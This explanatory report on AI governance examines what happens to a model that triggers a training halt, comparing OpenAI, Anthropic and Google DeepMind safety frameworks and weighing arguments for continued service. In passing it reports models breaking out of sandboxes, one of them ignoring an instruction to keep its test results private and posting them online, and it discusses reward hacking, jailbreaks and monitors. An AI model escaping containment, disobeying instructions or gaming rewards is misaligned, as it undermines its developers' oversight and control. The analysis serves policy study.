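# Commercial and government use of an AI model that has triggered a training halt

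## What a training halt stops and what it leaves undecided

A training halt stops further training of an AI model or its successors. A developer can impose one on itself, a government can order one, and an international agreement could require one. The aim is to keep a model that has shown a dangerous ability or behaviour from becoming more capable. A halt does not by itself determine what happens to the model that triggered it. The developer still has a working copy, and someone has to decide whether the company may sell access to it, whether government agencies may use it, and under what conditions.

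### How training differs from use

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with a user's input to produce an output. Training is the search for good values for the weights, which start out more or less random. In the first stage, called pre-training, the model predicts the next word throughout an enormous amount of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved them.

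Further training changes the same weights using a different signal. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as repairing software, a grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, or reward, only approximates what the developer wants. Models sometimes find risky or unintended ways to raise it, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has advised developers to set their graders to penalise reward hacking, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Another round of RL can therefore make a model both more capable and worse behaved.

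Inference means running a finished model to answer questions, which leaves its weights unchanged. One model's weights can even be built permanently into a chip. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion piece in Mint by researchers who think a global pause is feasible, recommends such chips because they could run an approved model quickly and would be of no practical use for training a new one.

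Training and inference overlap inside a laboratory. Reinforcement learning (RL) requires the model to produce attempts, which is a form of inference. According to OpenAI, its *Control Room* system for stopping research jobs within 35 seconds covers inference jobs, including the sampling of outputs for model training. A developer that stopped all inference on its research computers would also stop its RL, though pre-training on existing text could continue.

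A model can also become more capable, and so more dangerous, after training has stopped and its weights are fixed, because users can have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, or let it reason for longer before answering. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on the governance of inference, illustrates this with hypothetical figures. A capability that would need 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations of training if the model answered in a single pass might need only 10<sup>24</sup>, a hundredth as many, if the model used more computation to answer. OpenAI makes a related assumption in its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which treats any one-time test of a model as a lower bound on what people may later get out of it.

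### What sets off a halt

A halt trigger is a test result or event that, under a rule set in advance, requires a developer to stop training a model. The rule usually refers to a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability at which the developer's safety framework requires a response. OpenAI's framework has two such levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls adequate to that level.

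Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold requires judgement. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs automated test results together with other evidence, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. A developer can also act before it is certain. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra, and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

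Events as well as test scores can lead a company to slow development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the company's slowdown that summer: the early evidence about Astra, and a July incident in which OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data. OpenAI added that it needed an approach extending beyond its existing framework. Part of the slowdown therefore seems to have rested on a new judgement by the company rather than a trigger it had written down beforehand.

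When a training halt starts, the developer already has a working model. The model may be dangerous, since a dangerous ability is the usual reason for halting. The same ability may make it useful, because a model that finds software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the people who repair the software. The model may also be profitable, since the developer has already paid for the training and customers pay for inference.

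Existing rules give little guidance about using a model that has triggered a training halt. Several government rules apply once a developer uses more than a certain amount of computation in training, and *Beyond Training* found that all of them impose obligations on training and none on inference. OpenAI's September 2026 RL guidelines also cover only training, and The Indian Express noted that the company expressly excluded internal and external deployment.

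### The choices for a halted model

The halted model is the one whose capability or behaviour triggered the halt, as it was at that moment. What a developer may do with it depends partly on who uses it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes three stages. In research, staff train, test and use a model inside sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for practical work. External deployment is use by people and organisations outside the company, which in this report includes governments.

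Five courses are open:

1. Withdraw the model from everyone. Nobody uses it for practical work, inside the company or outside, though researchers may keep the weights and study them in a sandbox.
2. Keep it for internal deployment. Customers never get it, or lose it, while the developer's own staff and systems go on using it.
3. Serve a few vetted users, whom the developer or a government has admitted after checking who they are and what they want the model for.
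4. Serve everyone, with safeguards that block dangerous requests. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.
5. Serve it unchanged, on the terms that applied before the halt.

A developer can combine these options, for instance by giving vetted users the full model and everyone else a guarded version. All five assume that only the developer holds the weights. If it has published them, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, and the developer can no longer withdraw it.

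The list runs from fewest users to most, but having fewer users doesn't necessarily make a deployment safer. The models that broke into Hugging Face were internal ones, including versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes another case from the same summer, in which an unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. Staff often work with variants that lack the restrictions placed on a public product, so a malicious employee or an intruder could do more with an internal model than a customer could with the public version.

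A halt that also covers successors raises a further difficulty, because developers increasingly use their models to write the code for the next ones. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to writing internal AI code rose a hundredfold in about six months. A company that let its own programmers keep using a halted model could spend the halt preparing its next training run and restart from a better position.

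How the five choices rank depends on what triggered the halt. If the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the number of people with access matters a great deal, and a wide release without safeguards is the worst choice. If the model can automate AI research, much of the danger comes from the developer's own use. A customer who asks that model to draft letters adds little danger, though a customer who is a rival developer could add more. Keeping the model for internal use might then be the worst choice.

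### Halt, delay, recall and shutdown

Journalists use "pause" for several different measures. An invented developer, Larkfield, will illustrate the differences. It sells a model named Heron to the public and is training a stronger one, Osprey, which it plans to release in April.

Suppose that in March a test places Osprey above a threshold at which Larkfield has promised to stop training. Larkfield ends the training and cancels the run planned for Osprey's successor. It then adds safeguards to the version of Osprey it already has and releases it in April as planned. The training halt doesn't delay the release, and Heron's customers notice no change.

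Suppose instead that Osprey crosses no threshold, but its safeguards let through too many dangerous requests. Larkfield moves the release to June and keeps training the model, which makes this a release delay without a halt. OpenAI treats the two as distinct tools when it writes of "pausing internal training" or holding back models like GPT-6.1 Astra, but they often happen together. When OpenAI slowed work on the first Astra in August, Axios noted that this might delay the release, while a White House official described the same news simply as a plan to delay the release.

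A recall withdraws a model that is already in service. Suppose someone publishes a reliable jailbreak for Heron, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Larkfield withdraws Heron from its customers, or a government makes it do so, while Osprey's training continues in the same building. The nearest real case is from June 2026, when Anthropic disabled its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable's less restricted twin, for all customers after a US government directive on access, as *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026) explains.

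The last measure is a shutdown of all inference, in which Larkfield's machines stop producing output from any model for anyone. Heron's customers lose their service and Larkfield's staff lose their assistant. Any RL on Osprey also stops, because it needs the model to generate attempts, and only pre-training could continue. A shutdown therefore stops some of what a training halt would stop, and while it lasts it has the effect of a recall. Larkfield can, however, halt training and leave every customer connected.

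Developers can also stop some inference and leave the rest running. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused inference in its research clusters for jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then cleared those jobs to resume one by one. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. When it described these steps, it did not announce that it was withdrawing any product from customers. OpenAI can separate the two because its customer-facing service runs on more centralised infrastructure with its own means of taking a model down, as Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs*.

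The advantage of a complete shutdown for governments that distrust each other is that inspectors can confirm that a chip has no power. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, treats a shutdown as a last resort for states that do not trust subtler monitoring, and considers the loss of inference a serious drawback that would make restraint harder to accept. Some draft agreements, including the one in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), therefore permit inference on existing models while prohibiting large-scale training.

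### Who imposes a halt and who can lift it

There is no public record of a binding international training halt taking effect. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the White House Accord of September 2026, which six American companies signed, contains only voluntary commitments, and in October a campaign named Team Human was still asking for an international agreement to slow AI down. The actual cases are pauses that companies chose and orders from a single government.

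A company that pauses its own training also decides when to resume. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It tightened its defences, had teams of AI agents try to break out of them, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The public learned of the restart on 23 October, through reports such as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had meanwhile reported vulnerabilities from an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. Under a binding halt, someone other than the developer would presumably have had to agree before training restarted.

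The June directive to Anthropic was binding in that way, since the company could not lift it itself. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. But the directive governed who could use two finished models and did not order a stop to training. The company pauses did stop training, but they left the developer free to restart. A binding halt would stop training and prevent the developer from restarting on its own, and no developer has yet had to run a business under one.

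## How company safety frameworks separate serving a model from training it further

Without a binding halt, the closest thing to a rule for a halted model is in the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves. These frameworks treat training a model further and serving it externally as separate decisions, so a model can be in one of four positions: both, training only, service only, or neither. During 2026, OpenAI had a model in each position, at least roughly.

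| | Outsiders may use the model | Outsiders may not use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Further training continues | GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High in cybersecurity and on sale while OpenAI trained its successor | GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI was still holding back in November, after its frontier training had resumed |
| Further training stops | GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI cleared for release on 1 September with some training runs still on hold | Astra in early August, unreleased and with part of its training paused |

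Both cases in the bottom row are partial. On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By the time it cleared Astra for release, it had restarted its large reinforcement learning run and was holding back only some smaller experiments, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's halt later in September, after a model in training had reached the internet, was more complete. It covered both training and evaluation of the company's most capable models and lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. But the model that triggered it was a research model, not a product, so OpenAI did not have to decide whether to stop selling it.

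### What OpenAI requires at High and at Critical

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It rates a model High if the model significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. In biology, for example, a High model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, whereas a Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

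OpenAI may continue training a model rated High, but it must protect the model against theft and have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deploying it. For biology and chemistry, the company needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment. Cybersecurity has the same requirement, and before large-scale internal deployment the company also needs safeguards against the model causing harm on its own initiative. For AI research, the category in which the developer's own use is most dangerous, the specific entry lists only security controls and sets no condition on internal use at High. A High model in this category is one that helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would.

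At the Critical level, the requirements extend to development. OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. This rule applies in all three categories, not only cybersecurity. The framework also requires safeguards during development whether or not the company plans to release the model.

OpenAI can obey this rule only if it tests models during training. The framework's regular tests take place before deployment, when staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. During training, OpenAI selects a checkpoint (a saved intermediate version of the model) to test if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. A model that improves faster than forecast could therefore pass the Critical threshold before anyone checks. The framework's first version, which OpenAI (2023) called a Beta, had a more demanding schedule,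 with tests before, during and after training, including whenever a model's effective computation more than doubled.

### When development may resume

It is unclear what OpenAI has to do to end a halt, because "specified" could mean either that the company has written down what adequate safeguards would be or that it must also have them working. Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, is training a model called Osprey, which reaches Critical in March. Larkfield's engineers spend a week writing a standard that requires isolated machines and a monitor on every job, but installing these takes until June. Training resumes in March if a written standard is enough, or in June if the safeguards must work first.

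The wording of the halt rule supports the March date. OpenAI used "specified" in all three Critical entries, though it could have required the safeguards themselves, as it did in the High entries. But the framework also requires safeguards that minimise the risk during development, and a written plan does not reduce any risk until someone carries it out. The two passages are compatible if a written standard ends the general halt and each training run must then meet that standard before it restarts. Larkfield could resume work in March on any machines that already complied, and on the others as it upgraded them. This reading fits OpenAI's handling of Astra in August, when it paused only the work that did not meet its new controls.

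Version 2 contains no Critical standard, so an outsider would struggle to check whether the condition for ending a halt had been met. The safeguards listed in its appendix are examples for High, such as identity checks on users and monitoring of their requests. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one, but it was still applying version 2's threshold when it designated Astra as Critical in September 2026.

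### Whether a Critical model may be on sale during a halt

Version 2 neither forbids nor explicitly permits releasing a Critical model while its development is halted. The Critical entries restrict development and do not mention deployment. A Critical model also exceeds the High threshold, so OpenAI must presumably meet the usual condition for deployment, which is having safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. That condition does not depend on whether training is under way, so on a literal reading OpenAI could stop developing a model and keep selling it.

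A company might reasonably have more confidence in a finished model behind tested safeguards than in its next training run. Further training could give the model new abilities, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have completed their safety training. On a stricter reading of the framework, which calls for "extreme caution" with Critical models, it may still seem strange for a company to declare a model safe for millions of customers before it has worked out how to develop that model safely in its own laboratory. The company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough for a Critical model. OpenAI evidently believes this is possible, since it described Astra's Critical rating as requiring stronger safeguards "during development and before release".

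Version 2 does not define "further development". If the term includes every change to the weights, a halt would also prevent the company from training the model to refuse dangerous requests, one of the main ways of making it fit for sale. The company would have to rely on filters and restrictions around the model. The 2023 version avoided this by exempting "safety-enhancing development" from its restriction. Version 2 has no equivalent sentence, but OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably while preparing it for release.

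Version 2 also has few provisions for a model that is already on sale when a halt begins. OpenAI reviews a deployment again if its conditions change significantly, for instance if customers become able to fine-tune the model, or if there is reasonable evidence that the safeguards are not working as expected. A halt on a successor meets neither condition, so if Larkfield had adopted the same rules and Osprey reached Critical, Larkfield would not automatically have to reconsider Heron, the older model its customers use. This would be true even if the two models had been built in much the same way.

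### Who decides, and how a rival's release counts

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, decides on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. It also appoints the group's members and chair, can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards, and can make a decision without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, but only the full board can reverse it. OpenAI can ask outside experts for an opinion and have outside organisations test its models, but it does not need their consent. The executives responsible for the company's revenue therefore decide both whether to halt training and whether to sell the model.

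OpenAI's 2023 version included at least one measure aimed at this conflict of interest. It called for safety drills, recommended at least yearly, in which the company would rehearse an emergency and test its response against "the pressures of our business or our culture". Version 2 gave the drills lower priority in favour of continuous attempts to break the safeguards. These attempts can reveal weaknesses in a filter, but not how executives would behave when a halt becomes expensive.

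If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own corresponding requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to shifts among the leading developers.

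The clause applies to safeguards and does not mention the halt, but it could still shorten one. Development may resume once OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, and a lower standard would presumably be easier to specify and meet. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group assesses a deployment, it also considers the baseline risk created by other companies' models, which does not require a public announcement. A competitor's careless release could therefore make a sale easier to approve without OpenAI invoking the clause.

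### The 2023 version's separate ceilings

The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework would have barred a halted model from staying on sale. OpenAI scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after mitigations (measures taken to reduce the risk). It could deploy a model only if the score after mitigations was medium or below, and develop it further only if that score was high or below.

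A model that still scored high after mitigations could be trained further but not sold, and a model that still scored critical could be neither trained further nor sold. The score limit was lower for deployment than for development, so a company could not sell a model that it was forbidden to develop.

OpenAI left itself some flexibility by counting restriction to trusted users as a possible mitigation. The company might therefore have brought a dangerous model down to medium risk by choosing its customers carefully, but a model with that score would also have been eligible for further development. The 2023 version was also stricter about timing, because it required sufficient mitigations to be in place by the time a model reached critical risk.

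OpenAI had a good technical reason for abandoning these scores. Staff obtained the second score by repeating the capability tests on a model with its safeguards switched on, which OpenAI later called a flawed approach. A model that refuses a test question may still answer it for someone with a good jailbreak, so a low score can reflect a safeguard that has not been tested against a determined attacker. Version 2 instead requires a Safeguards Report, in which staff list the ways a severe harm could happen, match each to a safeguard and give evidence of how well that safeguard works. This is a better test of safeguards, but it replaced a fixed limit with a judgement about each deployment, so the framework no longer rules out selling a model that is too dangerous to develop.

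Version 2 also made the cybersecurity threshold easier to reach. The 2023 definition of critical included finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects", which perhaps no model will ever do. Under the 2025 definition, a model only needs to do this in many well-defended critical systems. OpenAI's current rule should therefore take effect earlier than the old one, though it does less to keep the model off the market.

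### Anthropic's pause commitment and Google DeepMind's reviews

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, distinguished the risks of deploying a model from those of possessing one, such as the theft of its weights. Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its progress outpaced its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. By 2025 the policy set separate security and deployment standards for dangerous models. If Anthropic could not meet the deployment standard or put an adequate temporary substitute in place, it would withdraw the model and offer customers a less capable one. It would pause a model's pre-training if the model reached the relevant level of ability before the security standard was in place.

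Anthropic's 2025 policy was clearer than OpenAI's about when a company had to withdraw a model from the market. It required Anthropic to withdraw a model if protection against misuse was inadequate, and to pause training if security was inadequate. In principle, Anthropic could have paused the training of a new model while continuing to sell an older one that met the deployment standard.

Anthropic changed its pause commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it did not have adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether a model's test result leads to a pause can now depend on how far ahead Anthropic is. OpenAI's clause on competitors is narrower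 on paper, because it permits weaker safeguards under stated conditions but does not cancel the halt.

A developer can also stop training without being obliged to. In late 2026 Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incidents, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Because the delay was voluntary, it is weak evidence about what the company would do after a bad test result.

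Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), if a model set off an early warning before suitable protections were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps such as more precise testing. A training halt was therefore one of several permitted responses. The September 2025 version concentrates on deployment. Before externally launching a model that has reached one of the levels, the company reviews a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. It extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that can greatly accelerate AI research, a use for which OpenAI's High entry has no specific condition.

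| Framework | Further training | Internal use | External use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Only at "high" or below after mitigations; safety work exempt | No separate ceiling, but tighter security and access from "high" upwards | Only at "medium" or below after mitigations |
| OpenAI, version 2, High | May continue, with security controls | For cybersecurity, safeguards against harmful action by the model before large-scale use | Sufficient safeguards before release |
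| OpenAI, version 2, Critical | Halt until a Critical standard is specified; safeguards during development | Safeguards needed regardless of release plans | No separate rule; the High condition presumably applies |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Pause if the security standard is not in place (pledge weakened in February 2026) | Security standard protects the weights | Deployment standard or adequate interim measures; otherwise withdrawal |
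| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Security measures matched to the capability level | Safety case review before large-scale use of models that accelerate AI research | Safety case review before launch |

The companies have written more detailed conditions for releasing a model than for training it further. A release happens on a particular date, which makes it a convenient point for a review. Training lasts weeks or months, so someone has to choose when to test the model and what result would justify stopping an expensive run.

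### OpenAI's three stages and its promised new framework

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 led it to add checks earlier in a model's life. According to its November account, a model goes through research, internal deployment and external deployment, and OpenAI requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the mix of safeguards changes between stages. During research, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees use a model for practical work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and code, according to IT之家. Isolation then protects much less, so OpenAI depends more on the model's own behaviour and on monitors that can stop it.

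This arrangement makes it natural to treat a halt as a research-stage event. A model that has already passed its reviews for internal and external deployment can remain in service while the company repairs its research systems. However, OpenAI's reviews control a model's progress towards release, and the November account does not specify when a problem found in research should send a released model back for another review. Whether it should depends on the problem. A misconfigured research network may not affect customers, but a tendency to break out of isolation could well be present in the released model if it was trained similarly to the model in research.

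OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for risk assessments both during development and after deployment, drawing on monitoring of released models and investigations of serious incidents. The framework covers cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such an assessment could give OpenAI a reason to reconsider a model it already sells, but a duty to assess a model is weaker than a duty to withdraw it.

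OpenAI has promised to replace the rules it applied to Astra. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across both training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* called this a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023. In September OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was working on a framework to codify the practice. Raj reported that by November every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case.

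OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by mid-November, when Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described the company's tests as part of the existing one. By then OpenAI had been selling a Critical model for more than two months, and its public rules still contained no Critical standard.

The company has since proposed limits that would also apply to other developers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to exceed an agreed level of capability, InfoCom reported on 1 December. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that these scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains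 a model makes by reasoning in steps. A model could therefore become more dangerous in use while staying below a limit defined by perplexity alone. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

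## The argument for serving a halted model, premise by premise

Company frameworks leave room for selling a model that has triggered a training halt, but a gap in the rules is not a reason to sell. Developers have given their reasons piecemeal, mostly when announcing a pause or a release. Put in order, the reasons form an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. A training halt exists to stop a model's capability from growing.
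2. Serving a frozen model, one whose weights no longer change, does not make it more capable.
3. Safeguards can hold the harm from its use to an acceptable level.
4. Withdrawing the model has real costs.
5. The developer may therefore serve it under restrictions.

The conclusion is only that restricted service is permissible, and it depends mostly on premises 2 and 3. If serving the model made it more capable, service would defeat the purpose of the halt. If the safeguards failed, the developer could justify service only by showing that withdrawing the model would do more harm.

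### What a halt is for

A halt can have aims other than limiting capability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company's six-week delay to pre-training would give it time to improve the security of its model weights and its models' alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as the company intends. The delay did not affect the availability of Anthropic's current models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). A developer can sell an existing model and still use a delay for safety work, provided the sales don't occupy the engineers and computers that the work needs.

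A more serious objection is that a halt responds to something the model can already do, and stopping training does not remove that ability. Some politicians object to such models existing at all. Halting the training of one would not satisfy Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

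Defenders of the argument can reply that premise 3 covers the danger the model already poses, so premise 1 doesn't have to. The reply works, but it makes the argument depend almost entirely on the safeguards. A developer that relies on it cannot also cite the halt as evidence that the model is safe to sell.

### How a frozen model gains ability

Premise 2 is true of the weights but not of what people can do with them. A model in use runs inside a harness, also called a scaffold, which is software that controls the model's inputs, memory and access to tools. Anyone can improve the harness without changing the model.

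ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's test, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. Astra first scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. It then scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The second run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the first.

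Letting a model reason for longer can also raise its score. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at the maximum, though it scored 35.2% with no reasoning at all. In the Provider Adapter, the setting hardly mattered, and Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that this was 34 points above Astra's best result in the Standard harness.

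The model can also gain abilities from new tools, including ones it builds itself. A third harness let Astra run code, and for one maze game Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize cautioned that results from this harness measure the model and its tools together.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the model's poor play to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output and no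 retraining. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra point the same way.

One could read these results as showing no gain. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards that reasoning may hide ability the model already has. ARC Prize also published both Astra scores together, so they don't show a model improving over time. On this reading, the remedy is better testing before the halt. OpenAI's framework already requires tests at the highest settings and with the best scaffolds available.

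But testers can't use a harness that nobody has written yet, and a harness may do more than reveal hidden ability. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments with nested brackets and Sokoban, a maze-like puzzle game. Researchers trained a student model to reproduce what a model of the same size did with a harness, but the training failed. They argue that a model able to carry out every individual step may still be unable to represent the whole computation. In that case, the model and harness together have an ability that the model alone lacks.

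A stronger model can also write the harness. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) examines a method in which a strong model writes reusable software to help a weaker one with a task, without changing the weaker model's weights. If the method works for dangerous tasks, a halted model could become more dangerous months into the halt because another company had released a stronger model.

There is some evidence that these gains shrink as models improve. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares harnesses for machine-learning engineering. Weaker models benefited from a specialised harness that searched through many alternative solutions, but stronger models did as well or better in a plain one. This is consistent with the ARC results, because ARC's Standard harness withheld memory that OpenAI's products normally provide, whereas the engineering study started from an ordinary working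 set-up. A strong model that already has good memory and tools may gain less from further improvements to its harness.

Premise 2 therefore holds only in a weaker form. A frozen model will probably gain ability more slowly than one in training, and the developer can control some of the sources of that gain, such as the tools in its own products and how long the model may reason. It has much less control over software that customers build around the model. A developer that relies on premise 2 would have to keep testing the model for as long as it is on sale.

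### How serving one model helps to build others

Even if the halted model never improved, its use could help someone build a stronger one. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, sells its halted model Osprey for six months. Customers ask Osprey to repair software, and the software's own tests show which repairs worked. Larkfield then has a large collection of realistic tasks with a grade for each attempt, which it could use to train Osprey's successor by reinforcement learning on the day the halt ends.

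Safeguards can produce useful data too. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions sometimes pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, its coding tool, and asks the user to review what the model was about to do. A record of the answers would show which actions users considered acceptable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He was arguing for slower progress, but insight from a model in use can also speed up work on the next one. Larkfield could agree to use Osprey's data only for safety research during the halt. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether Larkfield kept that promise, and Larkfield would have to specify what happens to the data after the halt.

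Rivals can learn from a model's answers as well. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, records the outputs and trains its own model to reproduce them. Some methods also train on the strong model's written explanations. A rival that did this to Osprey could gain some of its ability without its safeguards, and Larkfield's halt would not bind the rival. Amodei has called for measures against unauthorised distillation.

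Hiding the model's reasoning, as OpenAI does with Astra, keeps its explanations from anyone trying to copy it. The failed training in the scaffolds experiments also suggests that some combinations of model and harness are hard to compress into a single new model, though those experiments used simple puzzles. A rival could still learn from the model's ordinary answers. Limiting service to a few known customers would make copying easier to detect, and withdrawing the model would prevent further copying.

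The developer's staff can also use a halted model to prepare the next training run, and Amodei accepts that this needs a limit. He has proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, with an exception for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay critical of the company, objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capability. The objection is reasonable because the same improvement in automated testing, for example, could serve both.

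### Whether safeguards can hold the harm down

Under OpenAI's framework, a developer can argue that malicious users won't cause severe harm because the model refuses dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks, because monitors catch misuse before it reaches a serious scale, or because the people with access are trustworthy. Identity checks and classifiers that block dangerous requests are practical ways to meet these conditions.

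A safeguard that stops nearly every attempt can still fail against someone persistent. Suppose Osprey's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to extract a working cyberattack, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A person who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63

If monitors close the account after five attempts, the attacker's chance of success drops to about 5%. The attacker then needs new accounts, which identity checks make harder to obtain. Together, the layers can protect far more than any one of them alone. But real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each failure. Once someone publishes a reliable jailbreak, the first attempt may succeed.

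Serving the model and withdrawing it if something goes wrong is a poor plan for the harms these frameworks address. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the resulting harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Failed attacks and minor misuse might give the developer a warning. This is more plausible for cyberattacks, where an attacker may need the model's help through many steps that the developer can monitor. In biology, a user could get one crucial answer and do the remaining work in a laboratory, where the developer can't see it.

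Premise 3 also requires someone to decide how much harm is acceptable, and most of the people an attack would harm are not the model's customers. Developers now make that decision. Under Amodei's legislative proposal, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Such a law would give the public a say through its regulators, who could stop Osprey's training without deciding in advance whether it could be sold.

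### What withdrawal would cost

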